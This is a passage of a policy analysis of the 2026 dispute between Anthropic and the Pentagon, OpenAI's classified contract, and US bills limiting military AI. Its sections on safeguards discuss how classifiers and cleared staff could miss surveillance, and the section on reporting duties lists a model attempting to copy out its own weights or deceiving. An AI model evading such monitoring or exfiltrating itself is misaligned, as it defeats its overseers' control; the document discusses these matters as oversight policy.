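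| Milder measures | No evidence that the Pentagon considered any | The Pentagon could choose a clean break |
| Advance notice | The Constitution required it | A hearing afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

Under § 3252, the danger must come from an adversary who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a sensitive system. Lin read this as describing covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its only remaining argument was its distrust of the company. Lin held that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or being stubborn over terms.

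She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. This one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. He dated it 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The law also requires the Pentagon's notices to Congress to discuss milder measures, but they did not.

The D.C. Circuit's majority, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, used a broader definition. Under the 2018 law, anyone can pose the risk if they might "manipulate" a product's design or operation in a way that would "deny" its function. The majority did not doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It reasoned that Anthropic could pose the risk even without a remote switch, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each version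 and the Pentagon needs new versions. The majority also thought that Hegseth could exclude Claude entirely instead of studying each contractor's possible uses of it. On notice, it saw no harm in the lack of an earlier hearing, because Anthropic had challenged the decision afterwards and lost.

The rulings are compatible on what the statutes mean. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

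Both courts accepted that Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety is constitutionally protected speech, but they disagreed about whether it had caused the exclusion. The government noted that Anthropic had campaigned for years without punishment and was punished only after it refused the contract term. Lin answered that the usage restrictions had also existed for two years without trouble, and that Hegseth threatened designation only after the dispute had reached the press.

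The timing doesn't show whether the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's view, since he had tied the threat to the contract term two days earlier. But the government told Lin that the risk of hidden changes existed regardless of its contractual rights. She took this as a concession that accepting the clause would not have protected Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with the majority's account. The president's and Hegseth's posts also attacked the company's ideology and imposed penalties well beyond the loss of a contract. Lin was reviewing those posts as well as a designation, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the formal exclusion under § 4713. This difference in scope explains some, but not all, of the disagreement.

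Whitford (2026) reported that Judge Karen Henderson, the third member of the D.C. Circuit panel, had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing. In her dissent, she argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the surrounding words, including "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On her reading, the law covers deliberate and deceptive subversion, but not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

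### The consequences for safety training

The majority's reading could apply to every frontier developer, because they all train their models to decline certain requests, and each refusal denies the user a function. Motive is irrelevant under this reading, so training a model to refuse help with a nerve agent could meet the definition as easily as secretly limiting its help with military planning.

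The majority upheld one decision about a supplier that had refused a term the Pentagon considered essential. It did not rule that safety training is unlawful or that the Pentagon must exclude models that have it. Officials are unlikely to exclude every developer that trains refusals, because they would have no models left. But if nearly all suppliers fit the definition, officials have wide freedom to choose which to exclude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic makes a similar complaint in its petition for rehearing, saying the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

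The ruling also weakens one of the few ways a developer could enforce a restriction on a classified network, which is to train the model to refuse certain requests. Unlike a contract clause, a trained refusal works even when the developer cannot see what the customer is doing. It would be an imperfect barrier, particularly against mass surveillance, because a model asked to summarise one person's records may be unable to detect that the user is running a million similar requests. It would still give the public more reason for confidence than Anthropic's terms did. Under the majority's reading, however, it would be the kind of product change that can justify exclusion.

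Henderson's reading gives developers a reason to be open, because the law would apply to hidden limits but not declared ones. Under the majority's reading, a developer that declares its limits gains no protection and gives officials evidence for a designation. Some developers may respond by removing their limits. Others may disclose less about theirs, which would make the Pentagon's fear of hidden restrictions more reasonable than it was in Anthropic's case.

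A different constitutional argument might protect training directly. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) starts from *303 Creative*, in which the Supreme Court treated a designer's custom wedding websites as "pure speech", and then discusses how Anthropic trains Claude. If training choices also count as speech, the government would need much stronger grounds to force a developer to change them. The analogy is uncertain because both sides in *303 Creative* agreed that the websites were expressive, and the Pentagon would be very unlikely to agree that a model's training is.

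### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had misread the law, that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with precedent and with Lin's decision. It also warned that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national-security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

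Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when the legislative history describes a different kind of threat, though he accepted that legislative history does not settle what a law means. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is suggestive but a small sample. Unless the court changes the result, the § 4713 designation stays in force despite Anthropic's victory in California.

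### A costly refusal as evidence

Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of penalties would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the designation, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin blocked the directives and the § 3252 designation from 26 March, and the government pointed to reports that the company's revenue had kept growing, so the actual losses were probably smaller than Anthropic feared. But Anthropic could not have counted on a court's protection when it refused in February, so its willingness to take the risk is still some evidence of its sincerity.

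Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic was using the negotiations for public relations. A company that markets itself as careful may gain customers and staff from such a dispute. Patell and Guest's warning about sunk costs applies here, since an insincere company would also accept losses if it expected a large enough reward. The private emails count against Michael's explanation because Amodei took the same position in December, before the press coverage began, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The refusal is therefore fairly strong evidence that Anthropic was sincere about these two limits in February 2026.

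Anthropic's refusal is weaker evidence of how it would behave in secret. By late February journalists were following the negotiations closely, so the public would probably have learned of a surrender at once. The chance of discovery is far lower on a classified network, where a company that stands firm in public might still ignore signs of a breach that nobody else can see. The refusal also covered only two restrictions. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of the others and was apparently willing to consider exceptions to these two.

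Other companies learned what could happen if they refused the Pentagon. Lin observed that a public example works by deterring third parties, in this case presumably AI companies and defence contractors. Trade associations told her that their members had had contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and feared similar treatment without any formal process. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break, which showed rivals how quickly the Pentagon could replace a reluctant supplier.

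Together, the rulings suggest that a company may criticise military uses of AI but risks exclusion if it writes its objections into a contract. A developer that wants limits would do better to settle them before the armed forces depend on its model, when both sides can walk away more easily. It might also decide to negotiate quietly, because Anthropic's publicity appears to have angered officials as much as its terms did. That would be prudent, but the public would know less about which limits the company had asked for and which it had given up.

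Bargaining power also affects whether a developer can survive refusing the government. Within weeks of the designation, the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos. The same refusal might ruin a smaller competitor without a product that officials badly want, so other firms cannot assume they would fare as well as Anthropic did.

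## OpenAI's contract and the classified-network agreements of 2026

OpenAI signed its classified contract with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, hours after the government broke with Anthropic. It published some of the contract's wording the next day, so outsiders can check its claims more closely than Google's.

OpenAI's usage policies banned military use until January 2024, when the company removed that ban but kept a narrower one on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. In 2025 it won one of the Pentagon's four agreements worth up to $200 million. OpenAI explained in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had held back from classified deployment because it did not think its safeguards were ready. It later changed course, and in *A Tale of Three Contracts* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, dates the start of negotiations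 to the Wednesday of the week in which OpenAI signed. Altman later admitted that this was too little time.

OpenAI announced three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified deployment, including Anthropic's.

### The published terms

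OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, "operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols. "Applicable law" adds nothing to "lawful", and the Pentagon decides its own operational requirements. Any real limit must therefore come from the contract's more specific sentences.

OpenAI's red line on weapons is unconditional, but its contract forbids using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The same condition applies to other high-stakes decisions. If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not forbid the system from directing it. US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Pentagon's directive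 requires human "judgment" over the use of force, which the primer distinguishes from manual "control" of the weapon. A government lawyer could use this distinction to argue that the directive never triggers the contract's condition. A court might treat the two words as equivalent, but an unconditional ban would have avoided the question. Anthropic had asked for something close to such a ban, and the Pentagon had refused.

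The original surveillance terms mostly repeat existing law. Intelligence work involving private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, and with several statutes and orders, including the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The Pentagon may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, but almost any official monitoring has some constraint. The terms also prohibit using the system for domestic law enforcement, except where the law allows.

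On 2 March OpenAI announced stronger contract language, in which the Pentagon agreed that the system would not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons and nationals. It also states that "the Department understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal information it has bought. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, welcomed the limit on purchased data as a new and needed restriction, in comments that thezvi collected.

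Carson then looked for loopholes in the wording, as a hostile Pentagon lawyer might. FISA defines surveillance, roughly, as using a device to acquire the contents of communications, and he argued that analysing purchased location records falls outside that definition. He also argued that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply continuous activity, so a single query about who in Tulsa went to a mosque and booked a trip to New York might be neither. Finally, he thought "the Department understands" was weaker than a plain prohibition. His FISA argument is strained, because it would give the contract's express mention of purchased data almost no effect, and courts usually avoid reading contracts that way. His point about single queries is harder to answer. A court would have to hear the dispute before it could rule on either argument, and the people under surveillance would probably never learn of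 it.

The word "intentionally" leaves a different gap. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard passed on an informal opinion from his law firm's chief executive, who was surprised that the ban did not cover reckless or negligent surveillance. If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign group's contacts and it compiled profiles of hundreds of Americans along the way, the Pentagon could say it had kept its word because the analyst did not intend to monitor them. Amodei had raised much the same risk in Anthropic's negotiations.

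"Consistent with applicable laws" may mean that the ban and the law agree, or that the ban covers only what the law already forbids. On the narrower reading, Congress could shrink the ban by changing a statute. The president could also loosen the intelligence rules in the February text without Congress, because one of them, Executive Order 12333, is a presidential order.

Charlie Bullock considered the additions a significant improvement in how the contract handled surveillance, but noted that they did nothing about autonomous weapons and that nobody could judge them properly without the full contract. He was also puzzled that the Pentagon had accepted them just after punishing Anthropic for requesting something similar. Relying partly on private sources, thezvi reports that the Pentagon's last demand of Anthropic was that it allow analysis of bulk data on Americans. If that is right, either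 the Pentagon gave OpenAI what it had denied Anthropic, or its lawyers thought OpenAI's wording restricted the Pentagon less.

OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services without a new agreement. It did not quote contract language for this exclusion, as it did for other terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is binding. Military intelligence staff outside those agencies can presumably still use the system, since the contract has a clause on intelligence activities. None of the published surveillance limits protects foreigners abroad.

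### Does the contract freeze today's rules?

OpenAI says that later changes in law or policy cannot loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the relevant rules "as they exist today". In the published wording, only Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, carries the date of its current version, 25 January 2023. The years in the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 are part of the statutes' names, and Congress has amended both many times. Executive Order 12333 and the "applicable DoD directives" on intelligence have no dates. thezvi wrote that almost every legal opinion he saw rejected OpenAI's claim, though he could see a case for it on Directive 3000.09.

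The directive's 2023 date adds little protection because it appears in a sentence about testing, whereas the sentence about human control depends on whatever "Department policy" requires. If the Pentagon replaced the directive with a version that had weaker tests and no standard of human judgment, OpenAI could argue that the 2023 tests still applied to its system. But the new policy would determine when a weapon needs human control, and therefore when the contract's prohibition applies. An unpublished clause might protect the other rules from later changes, although OpenAI would have had strong reason to quote it.

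The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Designers of both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the situation.

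The directive's procedures are firmer than that standard. Testers must check that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask for instructions. Apart from certain defensive and non-lethal systems, autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before they enter service. Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic, is one of the officials who approve development. The deputy secretary can waive this review for "urgent military need", but must now notify Congress.

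The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. It probably does not cover a language model used to analyze intelligence reports and propose targets, even though officers may rely on the model when deciding whom to attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) observes that AI is already automating or advising on steps before anyone fires a weapon, as in the war in Iran, and that the directive's definitions fit these uses poorly. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official assured reporters that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, because it allows approved weapons to select and attack targets on their own.

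In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that some military AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new version was due within 90 days, by early September, with yearly reviews to follow. By early December there was no public sign of it, although the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it. The law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change.

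A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth what would protect troops and allies if a rapid rewrite shortened testing or reduced human judgment (Gallego, 2026). Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he expected the military to insist on weapons that work reliably. That is a good reason to expect serious testing but a weaker reason to expect human control, since a reliable weapon may need less of it. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

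### What the technical safeguards could detect

OpenAI relies heavily on technology and staff. It supplies the model only through the cloud, runs its own safety stack, and keeps engineers and safety researchers with security clearances "in the loop".

| Safeguard | What OpenAI could detect or prevent | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment | Installation of the model on a drone or other device | Targeting instructions sent from the cloud to a connected weapon |
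| Safety stack | Openly prohibited requests, or unusual numbers of similar ones | The legal authority for a request, the origin of the data, and what users do with the answer |
| Cleared staff | Context missing from a prompt, if users share it | Work that nobody shows them |

The cloud restriction is a real limit, because armed forces want autonomous weapons largely for places where the enemy has cut communications, and a weapon there could not reach a model in a data centre. OpenAI also argues that any fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, but the directive's definition depends on who selects the target, not on where the computer is. A connected drone could take its targets from a cloud model without an operator intervening. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking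 it, as a weapon system. Under that definition, a model in a data centre could be part of an autonomous weapon. Anthropic apparently gave the restriction little weight because it expected any such use to run through the cloud.

The safety stack includes classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers for prohibited content. OpenAI says its control of them will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. If so, that would be a clear advance on Claude Gov, whose risk scores Anthropic could not read. thezvi says Anthropic had more oversight than this, including engineers who could monitor queries, but the company's sworn declarations contradict him. Monitoring across many requests could also reveal mass surveillance that a model trained to refuse would miss because it evaluates one request at a time.

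But a classifier cannot reliably judge from a prompt whether a request is lawful. An investigator with a court order concerning one suspect could type Carson's query about the mosque in Tulsa, and an official searching purchased data for anyone who fits the description could type exactly the same words. Blocking the query may obstruct a lawful investigation, and allowing it may assist the surveillance OpenAI promised to prevent. OpenAI's staff could ask about the legal authority, but they would mostly have to accept the Pentagon's answer.

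The contract may also prevent OpenAI from being cautious. According to thezvi, both sides in Anthropic's talks believed that a clause allowing all lawful use would make it illegal to build a safety stack that refused lawful and otherwise safe requests. He did not vouch for this view, and OpenAI's claim to "full discretion" over the stack contradicts it. Altman added to the confusion by saying that OpenAI should not interpret the law, but also that it would refuse unconstitutional orders even if the Pentagon considered them legal.

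A properly authorized intelligence officer has good reason to resent a supplier's software overriding the decision of a court or a commander. The June memorandum reflects this concern. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. OpenAI's freedom to update its classifiers is hard to reconcile with that instruction unless officials approve material updates. If they do, OpenAI no longer has full discretion.

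Cleared staff might notice things a classifier cannot, but OpenAI's statement is vague about how many there are and what powers they have. "In the loop" could mean reviewing sensitive requests or just helping users with the product. Staff who became suspicious might also hesitate to ask questions, knowing that the Pentagon had treated an Anthropic executive's question about an operation as evidence against the company.

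OpenAI says that, like any party, it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms, though it does not expect to need to. But a lawful use that crosses one of OpenAI's red lines might not count as a violation. OpenAI would also have to discover any violation and accept the risk of a designation like Anthropic's. It told the government that Anthropic should not have been designated, and asked it to offer every AI laboratory the same contract. Both positions were in OpenAI's interest as well as Anthropic's, because a developer can insist on its limits more safely when its competitors have the same ones.

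### Eight companies on classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, and added Oracle a few hours later. SpaceX now includes xAI, which had reached a classified deal in February, days before OpenAI did. The approvals cover networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). A spokesperson said that some of the companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details.

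Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that the published standard was "lawful operational use". The Pentagon did not publish the contracts, say when the models would be available, or disclose what it was paying, if anything. It reported that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its unclassified portal, in five months. That figure shows how widely staff have adopted AI, but not which uses the classified agreements forbid.

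Michael defended the agreements by saying it was "irresponsible" to depend on one supplier. The dispute with Anthropic had shown the danger, and any careful buyer would want alternatives. But having many suppliers weakens each one's restrictions. If OpenAI's classifier blocks a request, an officer may be able to send it to another company's model. Michael also said the new group included open-source suppliers. The Pentagon can run an open model on its own machines without the developer operating any safeguards. OpenAI's safeguards could therefore work perfectly, and the company could keep its own promise, while doing little to prevent the conduct it prohibits.

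In her July letter to Hegseth, Warren asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, and whether OpenAI's wording on 1 May still matched the text of 28 February. She asked how xAI's February deal differed from the new agreements, and whether the Pentagon had offered anyone narrower terms that it had withheld from Anthropic. She also asked whether the contracts allowed "incidental, non-targeted surveillance". An answer would settle much of the argument over "intentionally". She also requested the changes proposed during the negotiations, which would show which limits the companies had sought and given up.

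Warren asked more pointed questions about Reflection, a start-up that had not publicly released any AI models when the Pentagon chose it for classified work. Outsiders could examine neither the terms of its agreement nor its technology, so they had even less information than they had about OpenAI.

Warren said that, despite a request in March, the Pentagon had told Congress only that the contracts allowed all lawful operational use on classified systems. It is unclear whether Hegseth answered the July letter or whether the companies have since changed their terms. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full contract could reveal capabilities or plans. But OpenAI had published its main restrictions with no obvious harm to security, so it is hard to see why the other companies' equivalent clauses should be secret.

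### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read and criticise a published clause. OpenAI released its first wording on a Saturday, and by Monday it had announced an amendment closing some of the gaps critics had found. Readers can also show that a claim about the contract goes beyond its text, such as the claim that it freezes today's laws in place. But the text shows only what the Pentagon agreed to, not whether it complies on a classified network.

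A technical limit can stop a prohibited use even when no outsider is monitoring it, but the public cannot see whether a classifier is running, what it blocks or how often OpenAI changes it. OpenAI could quickly relax the settings without changing the contract. The Pentagon would probably welcome looser settings, since OpenAI says it rejected a Pentagon request for "minimal refusal rates."

OpenAI's monitoring makes the company more likely to discover a breach, but its reputation suffers only if the public learns of the breach, which monitoring does not make more likely. OpenAI might prefer to keep quiet, because exposing the Pentagon would endanger the contract and reveal that its own safeguards had failed. Independent testers with clearances could reduce this problem by sending prohibited requests to the deployed system and publishing whether it refused them. They could check the cloud restriction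 even more easily, because they would only have to establish where the model runs, without judging whether anyone's purpose was lawful.

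## Bills in the US Congress to put the limits into law

OpenAI and the Pentagon can change their contract whenever both agree to, and its limits do not apply to other companies' models. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, and only Congress could repeal it. Members of Congress proposed several such laws in 2026, and the Senate Armed Services Committee included a version in its draft of the annual defence bill. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

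The bills had little existing law to build on. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, told a committee hearing that "we have really no guidelines for you all, really no law", according to a report carried by Newswav, and she blamed Congress for the gap. Earlier defence acts mostly require the Pentagon to notify Congress about rules that the Pentagon still writes itself. It must tell Congress when it changes or waives Directive 3000.09, and it must report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain in *The NDAA* (2026).

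### The Senate committee's draft

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets military policy each year. Congress treats it as must-pass legislation, so members attach other measures to it. The Senate committee finished its fiscal 2027 draft on 10 June. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the AI provisions largely follow a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier. The Republican majority accepted the provisions into the draft's base text.

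The draft would write the directive's loose standard of "appropriate" human judgment into law and add detail. Each system would have to:

- let human operators supervise it, and intervene or shut it down
- include a fail-safe that gives operators manual control
- supply its controllers with adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets

Investigators could examine the records after a mistaken strike, though for a neural network the records may contain less than the word "logic" implies. A log can preserve the model's inputs and outputs, but engineers often cannot tell why the model selected one target over another. Manual control is also hard to guarantee when an enemy has jammed the radio link, so the Pentagon would probably argue for a loose reading of the manual control requirement.

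The draft would also set up a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would be responsible for the realistic testing that the directive already requires. But the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, and it might then struggle to do the extra work.

The Senate Armed Services Committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI, and its summary lists an order to deploy AI agents across the department "at scale and speed". The draft also requires systems to comply with Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change.

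The House version is less prescriptive. A section titled "Update of Policy on Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems" would require the Pentagon to revise its own directive and consider many of the issues in the Senate text, but would let the Pentagon decide what to do about them. The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill on 5 June, the same day that President Trump ordered his own rewrite.

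### Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills

Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (S.4113) on 17 March, less than three weeks after the government broke with Anthropic. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, followed on 2 June with the longer *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S.4656).

| Subject | Senate committee's draft | Slotkin's bill | Gillibrand's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
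| Nuclear weapons | No AI in the decision to launch or detonate | No AI in carrying out a launch or detonation | The same as Slotkin's, and no AI in selecting nuclear targets |
| Autonomous weapons | Allowed, with human judgment, means of stopping them and testing | Lethal force allowed with "appropriate" human judgment and supervision; the secretary can waive this | Forbidden, apart from a list of mainly defensive types |
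| Surveillance at home | No monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting of individuals | The same four acts need an individual legal basis | Six listed kinds of analysis forbidden, with exceptions |

The nuclear bans may still let AI influence a launch decision. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office explains that the decision to launch should remain with the president alone. A president who relied on an AI system's warning of an incoming attack would still be making that decision, so neither Slotkin's bill nor the committee's draft would clearly prevent such reliance. Gillibrand's ban on AI target selection covers one step before the launch decision.

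Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the committee's draft would ban using AI to monitor or profile people in the United States. Liang found this ban less specific than the other Democratic proposals. Slotkin's bill requires a legal basis specific to the individual "regardless of the origin of the data used", which covers records the government has bought from brokers. It protects everyone in the country, whereas Gillibrand's bill protects only "United States persons", broadly citizens and permanent residents, while they are in the country.

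Gillibrand's wording also closes a loophole that Carson found in OpenAI's contract, where a single search might not count as "tracking" or "monitoring". Her bill forbids the Pentagon even to "query" information about such a person to identify them across datasets, map their contacts or give them a risk score. Its exceptions include defensive cybersecurity and specific, credible threats to military personnel or bases. The ban would still not cover some accidental profiling because it depends on the purpose of the search, as does the word "intentionally" in OpenAI's contract.

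Gillibrand's bill would generally ban the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons. It would still allow weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. It would also allow supervised autonomous systems to defend a base or a crewed ship against a sudden mass attack, where people may react too slowly. Those systems could target only objects such as missiles and drones. The bill would also cover a language model that recommends targets, which Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't. An official at under-secretary level or higher would have to approve such a use in writing after testing and legal review. The Pentagon would have to notify Congress 15 days before the first deployment of each category, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

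A critic named González told Responsible Statecraft that it was "misleading" to suggest the legislation would prohibit the military's use of AI. None of the three texts would do so, and their sponsors would mostly agree with González on this point. Slotkin's bill opens with the statement that the armed forces must "aggressively adopt" AI.

### What developers would have to report

Unusually, Gillibrand's bill places duties on the developers as well as the Pentagon. Contracts for frontier models would need a reporting clause, and the Pentagon would have 90 days to add one to existing contracts. A developer would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a model's attempt to copy its own weights out, foreign infiltration, or tampering with training data or safety filters. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or newly discovered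 "materially concerning model behavior", such as deception or a jump in hacking ability. The Pentagon would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees.

These duties would help a military buyer that cannot see how a developer trains its models, and they would make a voluntary promise of disclosure legally binding. California's SB 53 already requires developers to report some incidents, but to the state rather than the customer.

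The public would gain less, because the list of incidents covers faults in the model and attacks on it, but not forbidden uses by the Pentagon. If a developer's staff saw an officer compiling profiles of Americans, the clause would not require them to tell anyone unless the secretary of defence had made such incidents reportable. The secretary would also choose which models count as frontier models. Reports would go first to the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Michael held during the dispute with Anthropic. A developer might hesitate to send that office evidence that its model was unpredictable.

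### Who should decide

The case against company limits starts with the fact that Americans elect the people who command their armed forces, but not executives such as Amodei or Altman. Executives can write and change limits in private, and voters who dislike the result can't remove those executives. If a developer's leaders opposed a war, they could refuse to let their model help defend an ally. Many people who admired Anthropic's refusal would find that one alarming, even though the company would be using the same power. Michael's complaint that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations is the most persuasive form of this argument, because it concerned individual decisions during combat.

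Anthropic's defenders answer that a supplier who declines to sell something isn't commanding anybody, since the government can buy from a competitor or build its own system. The developer also knows its product's weaknesses better than the customer does, and engineers in other fields refuse to certify equipment for uses they think unsafe. The strength of this answer depends on how many suppliers the government has. When the Pentagon relied heavily on Claude, a refusal came close to a veto. Now that eight companies are on its classified networks, one company's refusal takes little power from elected officials, but it also does little to stop the use.

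The defenders also cite Amodei's point that law lags behind the technology, so a clause allowing any lawful use covers whatever Congress never considered. For example, Basumallik and colleagues note that the fiscal 2026 defence act gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to finish a framework for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to apply it to major systems, while developers release new models many times a year.

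The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that protection from surveillance should not depend on a company's conscience or an agency's restraint. Both can change. Google deleted its weapons pledge, and the Pentagon is rewriting its weapons directive. According to the report on Newswav, the Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If he was right, a statute would restrict the Pentagon little today, but it would matter more under a later secretary who wanted those things.

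The democratic argument against a private veto is a good one, but it favours Congress at least as much as the Pentagon. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces. Where Congress has made no rules, a lawful-use clause leaves the choice to appointed officials, who are more accountable than a company's chief executive but much less so than a legislature voting in public. Someone who objects to a private veto therefore has a strong reason to want a statute. Slotkin told NOTUS that she wanted "reasonable and not overly dictatorial limits" (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*).

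### A bill stuck for other reasons

The defence bill then stalled over matters unrelated to AI. Senate Democrats blocked it on 14 July in protest at the war in Iran (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate Democrats block $1.15 trillion defense bill over Iran war objections*). The vote was 50 to 46 in favour, but the bill needed 60 votes. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 to 212. The House had also arranged to attach to the bill the SAVE America Act, a voter-identification measure that Republican leaders in the Senate said they lacked the votes to pass (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

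The last entry in LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) is another motion, on 27 July, to take up the Senate bill. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists no text agreed between the chambers. A late agreement remains possible, since Congress passed the previous year's act in December. Negotiators could replace the Senate's AI provisions with the House's or drop them. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

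### What a statute would change

A statutory ban would apply to the contracts the Pentagon has already signed with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Those contracts permit every lawful use, so they would no longer permit a use that Congress made unlawful, and nobody would need to renegotiate them or see their terms. The ban would also cover open models, which the Pentagon can run without any developer's safeguards.

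Legislation would also ease the pressure on developers. If Congress banned the uses that Anthropic refused, no supplier could win a contract by offering them, and officials would find it much harder to call a refusal a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon couldn't negotiate the limits away, because Congress isn't a party to the contract.

A weak statute could still leave developers worse off than no statute. The Senate draft permits lethal autonomous weapons under certain conditions, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep Claude out of them for now. If the draft became law, the Pentagon could tell any developer seeking stricter limits that Congress had already settled the matter.

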